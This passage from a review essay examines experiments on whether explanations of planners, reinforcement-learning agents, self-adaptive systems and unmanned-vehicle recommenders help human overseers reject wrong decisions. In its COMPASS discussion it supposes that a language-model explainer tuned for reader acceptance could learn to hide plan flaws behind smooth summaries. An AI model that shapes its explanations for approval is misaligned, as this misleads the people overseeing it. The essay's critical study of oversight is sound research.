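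Gajcin and colleagues also used computed measures when they tested EARL, a library of "what if" explanations, on simulated bike-sharing. They took 100 situations in which the best and worst actions differed greatly in value, and generated explanations with four methods. Each method produced an explanation in 99 per cent of cases, but the methods differed widely in sparsity, the share of the situation's 38 features that the imagined alternative changes. The best method changed about 12 features (31 per cent) and the worst about 26 (69 per cent).

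Researchers can use such numbers to rule out bad explanations with little effort. Nobody will learn much from an explanation that amounts to "the system would have moved different bikes if these 26 things had been different". But an explanation with a low number isn't necessarily useful, and 12 changes at once may still be too many for a busy person. All these measures also take the system's decision as given. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure usefulness to people and call for user studies.

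In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed research on systems that explain themselves, ideally by detecting when a user needs an explanation and then producing one. They searched four digital libraries in April 2025 and kept 105 of the 507 papers they found. Most of the approaches were still conceptual, few had been implemented in practice, and the field had no formal or customary standard for evaluating them. The search required words such as "self-explaining" or "self-diagnosis", so it may have missed tools that researchers describe in other terms.

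The lack of a standard matters more because researchers also disagree about the purpose of explanations. Beyer and colleagues, whose project concerns an autonomous ferry, start from trust. They write that when people can see why a system makes its decisions, "a feeling of understanding what it does arises". But a supervisor can have that feeling even while the ferry is heading for a sandbank, so the feeling alone doesn't show that oversight has improved.

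Letting the system choose what to explain creates a further difficulty. If the system misinterprets a situation, it may detect nothing unusual and so offer no explanation when the operator most needs one. An operator who has learned to wait for explanations could then do worse than one who never had any, but none of these evaluations tested for that.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models make it much easier to produce fluent explanations for different readers. *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023) presents Chat4XAI, which uses ChatGPT to answer questions about an adaptive service's decisions. Its designers do not have to anticipate the questions, as they did with earlier dialogue systems.

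The researchers evaluated the explanations for fidelity (whether they match how the system decides) and stability (whether they stay consistent when the tool generates them again). Both are necessary. A language model can easily generate a convincing but false reason, and an operator who receives a false account of a decision may be worse off than one who receives none. But both are properties of the text that researchers can measure without readers.

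*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* covers language models that explain program code, decision modules and logs, and presents better understanding as a way to help users identify errors in a system's decisions. Identifying errors is the right benefit to hope for, and an experiment could test whether better understanding provides it.

The most recent user study in the field, *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026), measured something else. It presents COMPASS, which explains the plans of an automated planner. In one of its two test cases, three robots and a human worker must divide the jobs on a construction site, from preparing foundations to painting. A language model writes the explanation, and COMPASS chooses its level of detail, tone and format to suit the reader.

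It makes those choices by estimating how likely the reader is to accept the explanation. For each option, such as writing in paragraphs, it starts from past feedback:

r = (acceptances + 1) / (acceptances + rejections + 2)

It then turns r into a value:

value = 5 + 15 × κ × r^0.88

The factor κ is 1 if the option suits the reader's presumed state of mind, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. The exponent makes an improvement to an unpopular option count for slightly more than the same improvement to a popular one. The system can't observe the reader's attention or understanding, so it uses probabilities for them and picks the combination of options with the highest expected value.

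In a demonstration, AI experts accepted explanations in paragraph form 29 times and rejected them 8 times, which makes r about 0.77 and the value about 17 for a well-matched reader. After a run of bad feedback brought the totals to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, the value fell to about 11 and COMPASS switched to step-by-step lists.

The reader accepts or rejects the explanation, and the formula has no term for whether the plan is good or whether the reader notices when it isn't. Suppose that the planner has been using a far too optimistic success rate for a plumbing robot. Readers might find an explanation that dwells on this number fussy and reject it, but accept a smooth summary that omits it. COMPASS would then learn to write the smooth summary. Vázquez and colleagues did not observe this, but nothing in the design prevents it.

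The treatment of tired readers raises a similar worry. When predicted attention is low at the end of a long day, COMPASS shortens the explanation and switches to bullet points. A short text that people read is better than a long one they skip, but tired people also miss more errors, and a shorter text gives them less information for finding those errors. Which effect is larger is an open question. At this stage, COMPASS also assumes that someone else can supply the attention predictor.

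Vázquez and colleagues surveyed 32 people, made up of 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and four people from finance and management. Each participant read one explanation, rated its detail, tone and format from 1 to 5, and chose the style they would have preferred. They then read a new version in that style and rated it. For the construction case, the ratings changed as follows:

| | Ratings that rose | Unchanged | Ratings that fell |
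|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (15) | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Non-experts (13) | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Finance and management (4) | 3 | 2 | 7 |

These results are modest for a tool that had just given people the explanations they asked for. The non-experts' ratings were almost as likely to fall as to rise. This may be partly because the language model didn't reliably produce the requested style, or because readers couldn't recognise it. Of the 19 people who first received a highly detailed explanation, 12 described it as a summary.

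Most participants nevertheless reported that the new version helped them understand the plan better. Almost everyone in the finance and management group rated this a 4 or a 5, even though their other ratings had mostly gone down. Vázquez and colleagues take the answers as a sign that adaptive explanations could support understanding, but they call the results indicative. Even "indicative" may be too strong, because everyone was reading about the same plan for the second time, which would help with almost any text, and the study included no questions to test their understanding.

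The same research contains a better opportunity to study oversight. Before planning, a language model converts a written description of the site into a file for the planner. With files from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the planner found a workable plan for only 4 of 20 versions of the construction problem. Vázquez and colleagues traced the failures to incomplete descriptions, one of which included no robot or worker able to do the finishing work. With files from DeepSeek-V3.2, the planner found a plan every time.

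If all three models started from the same incomplete descriptions, DeepSeek may have filled the gaps by adding robot skills that nobody had specified. Vázquez and colleagues suggest having a person check the problem description before the explanation stage. To test whether the explanation improves oversight, an experiment could include some plans that depend on an invented skill and count how many readers notice, with and without the explanation.

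### Asking people to judge a change

Some researchers working on related systems have started to question how explanations are evaluated. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for judging explanations by what people observably do with them, such as debugging an agent or working alongside one, with questionnaires as a complement.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports an online experiment on agents that learn from human feedback, where the person who gave the feedback has to judge whether the agent's new behaviour is better than the old. People tended to assume that it was. The researchers compared a control condition with three ways of showing the old and new behaviour side by side: in the same situation, in random situations, or in situations chosen to bring out the contrast. The contrasting demonstrations helped people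 evaluate the update more accurately and counteracted the assumption that feedback always helps.

A retrained agent differs from a website that adds a server during a surge, and online participants are not trained operators. But the participants, much like operators, had to judge whether a change was for the better. Their default assumption also resembles a response bias towards acceptance. Encouragingly, the best method worked against this bias, and it did so by showing people the consequences of a change instead of giving them reasons for it. For SWIM, the equivalent might be two forecasts of response times and revenue, one with the proposed adaptation and one without.

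*MUSE* (2026) makes the comparison that Metzger and colleagues at first considered unfair. Participants watch and correct AI agents that carry out data-science projects, such as predicting film ratings. In the baseline condition, they see the agent's raw logs, including its code edits, plans and error messages, and can send it feedback through a chat window. Two other conditions offer different levels of abstraction and interactive support. The researchers used both a weaker and a stronger language model as the agent so that participants would see different kinds of error.

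Participants without the new tool still have real information, a way to intervene, and real mistakes to find. A study of a self-adaptive system could copy this design, but it would need more participants. MUSE had 15, or about five per condition, and with so few, only a very large benefit would stand out from the ordinary differences between individuals.

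## Experiments on explanations of automated plans and learned policies

Researchers who work on robots and game-playing agents have occasionally run the test that studies of self-adaptive software mostly lack. They show people a mixture of right and wrong decisions and count how many of each kind people accept. The clearest example is *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results.)

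Their robot delivers packages inside a building and tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. These goals conflict, as the goals in SWIM do, and the planner again trades them off with a weighted sum. If the person in charge would weight the goals differently, the planner's best route may not be best for that person.

### How a contrastive explanation is built

A contrastive explanation says why one option was chosen rather than another, so it needs an alternative for comparison. Sukkerd and colleagues' program finds alternatives by planning again. For each goal in turn, it looks for a route that beats the robot's route on that goal by a set amount and is otherwise as good as possible. The alternative must also be undominated, meaning no other route is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A route that was slower, riskier and more intrusive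 than the chosen one would reveal nothing about the robot's priorities.

If the set amount is tiny, the alternative is almost identical to the original, but if it is large, no route may meet it. The program therefore penalizes routes that miss the amount instead of ruling them out.

The explanation then follows a sentence template. It states what the robot would gain and lose by choosing the alternative, and that the robot rejected it because the gain was not worth the loss. In one example, the alternative is five minutes shorter but raises the expected number of collisions by 0.4. If no route improves on the robot's for some goal, the explanation states that the plan already achieves the best possible value for that goal.

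The operator can then check the robot's choice with arithmetic. Suppose an operator values travel time at $1 per second and a collision at $500. The alternative saves $300 in travel time and adds $200 in collision risk, so the robot chose wrongly for this operator. If a collision costs $1,000, the added risk is $400, which exceeds the $300 saved, so the robot was right.

### Accepting and rejecting routes

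Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 99 after removing those who failed checks on the arithmetic or on an easy problem. Each worker received a cost profile that set dollar prices for travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and applied it to three scored plans. About half the plans were the best available under the worker's profile (aligned), and the planner had produced the others using different, randomly chosen weights (misaligned). Workers said whether each plan was the best option and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

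The 49 people in the control group saw the route on a map, with its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 saw the same information plus one to three contrasting alternatives.

The odds of a correct verdict were 3.8 times higher with explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Sukkerd and colleagues also describe this as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which is a mistake, because odds are not probabilities. Their regression coefficients give a better idea of the benefit. The log-odds of a correct verdict are 0.75 for an aligned plan without an explanation. An explanation adds 1.34, and misalignment subtracts 1.01. A misaligned plan with an explanation therefore has log-odds of 1.08, which is a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.08), or about 75 per cent.

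The same calculation gives the other three percentages, all for a typical participant and a typical question (the model's random effects set to zero). Sensitivity and bias follow from them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned plans accepted | 68% | 89% |
| Misaligned plans rejected | 44% | 75% |
| d′ | 0.30 | 1.89 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.28 |

Without explanations, people judged fewer than half of the misaligned plans correctly. They tended to approve plans and could barely tell misaligned ones from aligned ones. With explanations, they became much better at telling them apart, catching more misaligned plans and rejecting fewer aligned ones, which is among the most encouraging results in this field.

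The steady bias is less informative than it looks, because the regression assumes that explanations raise the log-odds equally for both kinds of plan, which nearly guarantees a steady c. Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects, but with 297 answers they could easily have missed a moderate one. The overall improvement is well supported, but its division between aligned and misaligned plans is an estimate.

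Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points, from about 2.8. People were about as confident on misaligned plans as on aligned ones, although their verdicts on misaligned plans were clearly worse. They therefore had no sense that they were about to approve a bad plan. With explanations, they still approved about a quarter of the misaligned plans, and did so with more confidence.

This experiment is closer to oversight than a comprehension test is, because people compared the robot's choice with a standard from outside the planner and could wrongly accept or wrongly reject that choice. The results therefore include both a hit rate and a correct rejection rate.

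### What the participants did not have to do

Participants had to decide whether a better route existed. The explanation gave them candidate routes and their costs, while the control group had to search the map for candidates themselves. This help would be useful to an operator, but the experiment doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. A third group that saw the alternatives and their costs, without the sentences about why the robot rejected them, might have done just as well.

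The candidates also come from a search that uses the planner's weights for every goal except the one it is trying to improve. An operator with very different priorities might prefer a route that the search never produces. After seeing three alternatives that are all worse, this operator could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the robot's plan is the best.

Participants also didn't have to work out what they wanted, because the cost profile specified it. A hospital manager has no such profile, and may realise only on seeing the route that the robot shouldn't pass a ward at visiting time. The manager might also be swayed by an explanation stating that five minutes are not worth 0.4 collisions, while participants had much less reason to be, since they had the profile in front of them.

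The experiment asked participants for a verdict on every plan and ended the task there, so they never had to notice a problem unprompted, stop the robot or choose a different route. They were also crowdworkers, who may not judge plans as trained operators would.

### When the planner's map is wrong

In this experiment, the robot had its facts right, and all the errors were in its priorities. Suppose instead that movers have stacked crates in a corridor that the robot's map still shows as clear. The planner sends the robot through at full speed and estimates zero collisions. The explanation describes the collision risk as already the lowest possible and offers no safer alternative, because none exists according to the map. An operator could know exactly how serious a collision would be, do the arithmetic perfectly and still approve a route that sends the robot into the crates.

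An explanation that the planner computes from its own model cannot identify an error in that model. At best, it states the false assumption to an operator who knows better. An operator who has seen crates in the east corridor might object to "The east corridor has no obstacles", but would find little to object to in "Expected collisions: zero" because it doesn't mention the corridor.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation in the method called model reconciliation as an update to a person's beliefs about the robot's situation, after which the robot's best plan also looks best to the person. For example, if a commander's map shows an open door where rubble now blocks the way, the robot reports the rubble, which explains its detour.

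In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method with a mock search-and-rescue robot. The 27 participants played a commander outside a damaged building with an outdated map. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for explanations mostly reached the right conclusion, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

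The experiment measured how well participants judged plan quality, but not whether they could detect the robot's errors, because the robot's map was always accurate. Participants did well by believing every update. The researchers warned them that approving an impossible plan would lose them 400 points, but included no impossible plans. Participants were also scored on whether they drew the conclusion that the explanation supported. Some explanations showed only that a plan would work, and participants tended to recognise that these did not prove it optimal. This is evidence that they read carefully, but someone who carefully read a false update would still adopt the robot's mistake.

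With a small change, this would be a strong test of oversight: the experimenter could corrupt the robot's map in some rounds and give the commander another source of information, such as a camera. The shortest explanation lists only the map differences needed to make the plan look optimal, so it could omit the one that would reveal a faulty sensor. When Chakraborti and colleagues had people write explanations themselves, most listed every difference unless told to keep the information to a minimum.

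*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) shows how an explanation can reveal what a robot has wrong about its surroundings. The researchers trained a simulated robot to make coffee in an unchanging kitchen, then removed, moved or blocked an object, which made the robot fail. All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of how the kitchen should have looked for the robot to choose the right action.

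People with these images identified the cause 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people without them. Random guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time, because people had to pick one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it. The images helped in all four scenarios. In the hardest, where a non-essential object had disappeared, almost everyone without the images and nearly three quarters of those with them failed to identify the cause.

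The images work because people can compare the robot's expectation with the real kitchen. For the crates, the equivalent would be the robot's map of the corridor beside a live picture. But Singh and colleagues told participants that the robot had failed, so they measured how well people diagnose a failure rather than whether they notice one. People in both groups also took about three and a half minutes per scenario, which is too slow for many interventions. Trust scores were higher with the images, even though the robot had failed every task. This may be harmless if people were rating the helpful error report, and one questionnaire item did ask about "the tool". Still, it is a good reason not to treat higher trust as better-calibrated trust.

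Another way to deal with a faulty model is to get the explanation from a different source. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), 30 participants accepted or rejected plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. A language model had written the plans, and half of them were wrong. On average, participants judged 1.52 of 2 plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them. This difference was statistically significant, but trust did not change measurably.

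Error detection improved without a rise in trust, which is what a designer of oversight would want, but the explanations contained the answer. They stated whether the plan was right and, if it was wrong, named the missing or impossible step. The researchers had prepared them by hand, and participants read them before deciding. The result therefore shows that people mostly believe an accurate checker. Surprisingly, participants still got 12 per cent of the verdicts wrong. The language model that made the faulty plan could not be relied on to write such an explanation, so the experiment is better evidence for independent checking than for planners that explain themselves.

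### Predicting what an agent will do

Studies of agents trained by reinforcement learning more often test prediction. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), 120 crowdworkers watched an agent play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. Participants could ask why the agent did something, or why it didn't do something else. The answers came from a diagram of causes and effects that the researchers drew in advance, with the strength of each link learned during training. For example, the explanation for not building barracks would be that the agent needed more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

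Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a right answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. The group with causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, compared with 8.53 for the group without explanations. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people who only watched the game had learned very little about how the agent would behave.

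The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues had expected better understanding to promote trust. They suggest that more interaction may be necessary, or that their agent may be an untrustworthy player. If the agent did play badly, unchanged trust could be a good result. The study can't show whether it was, because the researchers never asked whether an action was good.

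An operator who can predict a system's next action has more time to stop it. But a person can learn to predict a bad policy perfectly and still assume that its choices are right.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested both description and prediction, and found one hint of error detection. The 124 participants, none with training in AI, watched an agent choose which of four objects to attack in a simple war game. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's estimates. Another saw reward bars, which split the agent's predicted score by type, much as XRL-DINE does for SWIM. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

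People who saw both displays described how the agent worked significantly better than people who saw neither, but their predictions were not consistently better. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both displays predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, despite having at least eight minutes per decision. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. This is worrying for oversight because operators most need to understand surprising decisions.

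The agent also had a flaw. During training it had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and it had learned to expect heavy penalties for doing so. Those expected penalties also lowered its estimates for attacks on enemies, even when there was no danger of hitting a friend. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the reward bars, which exposed the flaw by showing penalties that made no sense. About half the participants saw the bars, so roughly seven in eight of those who did never mentioned it. Nobody had asked them to look for faults, and an operator told to do so might well do better.

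Operators also have to remember what they learn about a system. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tested 39 people on how a robot would act, and tested 30 of them again about a day later. It also measured how far each answer fell short of the robot's best path, which distinguishes small errors from complete misunderstandings. The repeat test and the graded scoring are sensible refinements of a prediction test, but both still treat the robot's policy as the right answer.

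### Opinions of an explanation and results on the task

The weakest experiments measure only participants' opinions. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that research on explaining learned agents often doesn't involve users and, when it does, tends to rely on ratings.

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* by Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) shares its central idea with Sukkerd and colleagues' work from the same year, but measured preference. One hundred crowdworkers saw routes on three grid maps, each with seven styles of explanation, and rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. Adding a reason such as "because it leads to the shortest route" raised both ratings.

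A shorter explanation covered only the critical points, where the choice of move made a difference. When asked to choose, 58 per cent of people preferred a plain list of every move and 26 per cent preferred the shorter explanation. People also trusted the list more, although it gave no reasons. They may have taken its length as a sign of thoroughness. Every route in the study was optimal, so greater trust could not lead anyone to accept a bad one.

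Expert users can provide more useful opinions, but they are still opinions. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, criticise causal diagrams of the kind that Madumal and colleagues used, because in games with many units they often show obvious relationships, such as that attacking units damage the enemy's base. Their tool shows relationships between broader features of the game, such as the numbers of each type of unit. In an exploratory study, experts found it useful for inspecting an agent's strategy, so it seems worth testing on strategies with a planted flaw.

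Two very small studies asked people to investigate or repair faulty agents. In *ASQ-IT* (2023), 13 participants investigated simulated driving agents with abnormal behaviour, including one that tried to hit other cars. Eight used an interactive tool for querying the agent's behaviour and five used a standard summary, too few for a reliable comparison. *Interactive Explanations* (2021) asked 13 people to repair an agent that failed at three points in a Super Mario level. This tested intervention, but everyone used the researchers' tool, so we can't estimate how much the explanations helped.

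The best recent evidence on outcomes comes from *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* by Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026). Its 131 participants planned a family's afternoon that was too short for everything the family wanted to do. Each of 19 goals was worth points that only the participant could see. For up to 15 minutes, participants told the planner which goals to enforce, looked at the resulting plan and tried again. The explanations described conflicts between goals, such as a sports match that leaves no time to cook dinner, and what the family would have to give up to fit in another goal.

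Half the participants chose questions from a fixed menu and received template answers. The others could ask a language model anything, or pick from its suggestions. The language-model group rated the explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans. But their best plans averaged 20.8 points out of 27, against 20.5 for the template group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten people in one group and nine in the other found the best possible plan.

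People who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher, but there was no such pattern with the templates. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that engaging with the conversation helps. It may help, but keener participants would probably both ask more questions and make better plans.

The experiment had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found that explaining goal conflicts worked better than explaining nothing. The results therefore don't count against the value of the conflict information. Participants rated that information as more helpful when they received it through conversation, but their plans were not measurably better. The ratings alone would have suggested that conversation was a clear success.

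## Laboratory experiments on supervising unmanned vehicles

Human-factors researchers study a similar question about transparency, which is how much a display shows of an automated system's goals, reasoning and expected results. Their experiments on unmanned vehicles are especially useful because many of them measure how often people accept right advice separately from how often they reject wrong advice. In the largest series, more transparent displays led people to accept more right advice but did not help them reject more wrong advice.

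### The task

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments on one simulated task. Two unmanned vehicles are available for a mission, and software called the Recommender proposes one of them as Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or chooses the other vehicle, Plan B.

The better vehicle depends on three scores: how long it takes to reach the search area, how easily outsiders could detect it, and how much fuel it uses. Lower scores are better, and each mission gives the scores weights, such as 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Conditions such as rain on a vehicle's path change its scores. Suppose fuel counts for 80 per cent, and the first vehicle needs 40 units of fuel while the second needs 45. Rain on the first vehicle's path adds 10 units, so the second vehicle is better. If the Recommender does not account for the rain, it will propose the first.

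The goals conflict much as they do in SWIM. But the researchers set the weight of each goal, as Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan did for their delivery robot, so every proposal is either right or wrong.

### Three levels of transparency

Many of these researchers design their displays around the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which came out of the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. As Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, explains, it sorts the information that an operator might need into three levels:

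- Level 1 covers goals: what the system is trying to do, its current state and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers reasoning: why it proposes that action, including constraints and trade-offs.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes: what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

The levels follow an older theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean and then project what will happen next. For SWIM, a Level 1 explanation might be "removing two servers to save money", Level 2 "traffic has fallen by half since noon", and Level 3 "pages should still load within half a second". The display for each level usually includes the levels below it.

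### 131 students and 200 missions

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave the task to 131 undergraduates. Each student completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one, and the order varied between students. They had up to 25 seconds per mission, and after each one they learned whether the Recommender had been right and whether they had. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time, but the students knew only that it was "reasonably reliable".

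The low-transparency display showed how the Recommender ranked the three scores by importance, which roughly corresponds to Level 1. The high-transparency display added Levels 2 and 3 by showing which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, with a bar chart of how it calculated that score. A symbol above the bar marked each condition in the calculation, with the amount it added or subtracted.

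Students could find the Recommender's errors by comparing the chart with the map. If it had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, and if it had miscalculated the effect, the chart showed the wrong number. Rejecting every proposal that contained a mistake would sometimes have been wrong, because in a tenth of the missions with right advice the Recommender made a mistake too small to change the answer.

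| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hit rate) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for wrong advice. (The original article printed the two hit rates the wrong way round in one table, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) put right in a *Correction*.)

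At these rates, the students would needlessly reject about seven right proposals in 100 missions with high transparency, down from ten or eleven, and would still accept about seven wrong ones. The rise in d′ shows that they were better at telling right advice from wrong, but nearly all of the improvement came from accepting right advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong proposals, even though the screen showed the faulty calculation.

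The students chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time in practice missions without advice, but only 72 or 73 per cent of the time when the Recommender was wrong. The comparison is loose, because the missions with wrong advice may have been harder. Still, the wrong advice probably led some students away from an answer they would have found by themselves, and seeing the reasoning didn't prevent this.

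Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice. Whether the students themselves did so again depends on the costs. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the best value of c is

c = ln(share of advice that is wrong / share that is right) / d′

which is about −0.5 for the high-transparency display. The students averaged −0.39, so they were still slightly too suspicious. If a missed error does twice as much harm as a needless rejection, the best value is about −0.2, and they were too accepting.

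Trust also rose with transparency, though it stayed below the middle of the scale and the students were no better at stopping bad proposals.

### Labels that state the software's confidence

About half of the students (67) also saw a label on each proposal showing whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Highly confident proposals were right 90 per cent of the time and somewhat confident ones 60 per cent, and the researchers told the students these rates in training. They thought the weaker label might prompt people to examine the reasoning more closely, so that the labels and the high-transparency display would work better together than either did alone.

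Students with the labels did no better overall than students without them, on any measure, and the labels didn't make the high-transparency display more useful. The students did respond to them, though:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time per correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

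Participants spent almost two seconds longer on the lower-confidence proposals and were more suspicious of them, but they were not measurably better at telling correct proposals from incorrect ones.

That is a sensible response to an accurate label, but it can't help much here. With a d′ of 2, someone who adjusted their bias perfectly to each label would be right in 88.8 per cent of missions, compared with 87.3 per cent for someone who used the best single setting without labels. A gain of 1.5 percentage points is easy to miss in an experiment, and real people would gain less because they wouldn't adjust perfectly.

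Confidence labels can help more when low-confidence advice is usually wrong. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft compare with their own, pilots had to handle in-flight icing. Those who saw how confident the automation was followed its wrong advice less often. But its low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. This approach also rejects the low-confidence advice that is right.

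Confidence labels are dangerous when the system is confident but wrong. In the 2024 experiment, students let through 36 per cent of the wrong proposals labelled "highly confident". A website with a broken traffic sensor could also label a bad decision "highly confident", because it would base both the decision and the label on the same faulty readings.

### Repeating the experiment

The Western Australian researchers have found a similar pattern several times. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) tested whether transparency still helped when people had a second task, and Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested it under time pressure. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, sensitivity improved in both experiments, but more because people accepted correct advice than because they rejected wrong advice.

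Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test with 193 participants in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Participants scored a hit only if they accepted correct advice and also correctly stated whether the information behind it was accurate, which made it harder to score well by agreeing with everything. The high-transparency display raised the hit rate from 88 to 94 per cent and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 to 13.5 seconds. It had no measurable effect on trust or on how often people rejected wrong advice.

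In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) reported two more experiments, with 73 and 88 students and a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. High transparency again raised hit rates, from 88 to 92 per cent in the first experiment, but did not improve rejection of wrong advice in either. This time it did not significantly increase overall sensitivity, although in the second experiment sensitivity was higher with high transparency by the last block of missions. Practice may matter, since people need time to learn to read a complicated display.

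The same researchers then pooled six of their group's experiments, including these two. Overall, high transparency produced more hits, higher sensitivity, faster decisions, lower workload and more trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the advice, and it did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. This is good evidence that the pattern is real for this task, though it comes from one research group and mostly from students aged about twenty.

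Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also tested letting people ask for the extra information when they wanted it. The idea was that people would read more carefully what they had chosen to see. Participants asked for it on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, where almost a quarter never asked. They did no better than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a wrong choice would cost them more of their bonus. If operators behave in the same way, an explanation shown only on request may go unread when a decision looks easy but a wrong choice could do serious damage.

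A display can also show the analysis without a proposal, leaving people to reach their own conclusion. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) compared displays with and without a proposal in a study of 142 students. Without a proposal, students were slightly better at judging whether the displayed information was accurate (94 against 93 per cent), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85 against 89 per cent). The extra information improved their choices only when a proposal came with it. Moving from a medium to a high level of information raised trust from 2.14 to 2.57 but had no measurable effect on which vehicle people chose.

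### Experiments with other results

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) got a much better result for oversight in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Their participants also chose between a Plan A and a Plan B for a group of unmanned vehicles, using one of three displays. According to figures in Bhaskara's review, adding the software's reasoning to the bare plan raised acceptance of correct advice from about 76 to 87 per cent and rejection of wrong advice from about 55 to 67 per cent. Adding statements about uncertainty as well, such as that it was unclear how fog would affect speed, raised acceptance only to 89 per cent but raised rejection to 81 per cent.

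The signal detection formulas applied to these averages give a d′ of roughly 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1 for the three displays. Going from the second display to the third also made people less inclined to agree with the software, with c moving from about −0.3 to −0.2. Trust in the software's recommendations was nevertheless higher with the fullest display than with the bare plan, so trust and error detection both improved here.

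In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), participants defended a base with a team of unmanned vehicles. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft list it among studies in which transparency made people's use of advice more accurate. Bhaskara reviews an earlier report from the same line of work. In that report, people accepted correct advice most often with the fullest display, which again included uncertainty, but they rated it the least usable. The report gave no significance tests, but if both differences are real, a designer who relied on the usability ratings would have dropped the display that most helped people accept correct advice.

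Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021) found the opposite. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's summary of that experiment, more transparency made people agree with the advice more often, reject less of the incorrect advice and become worse at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice.

### What might explain the disagreement

Time limits probably explain little. People in the Western Australian task got no better at rejecting wrong advice, whether they had 25 seconds or 60. Correct decisions took only 10 to 18 seconds on average, so most people had time left to check.

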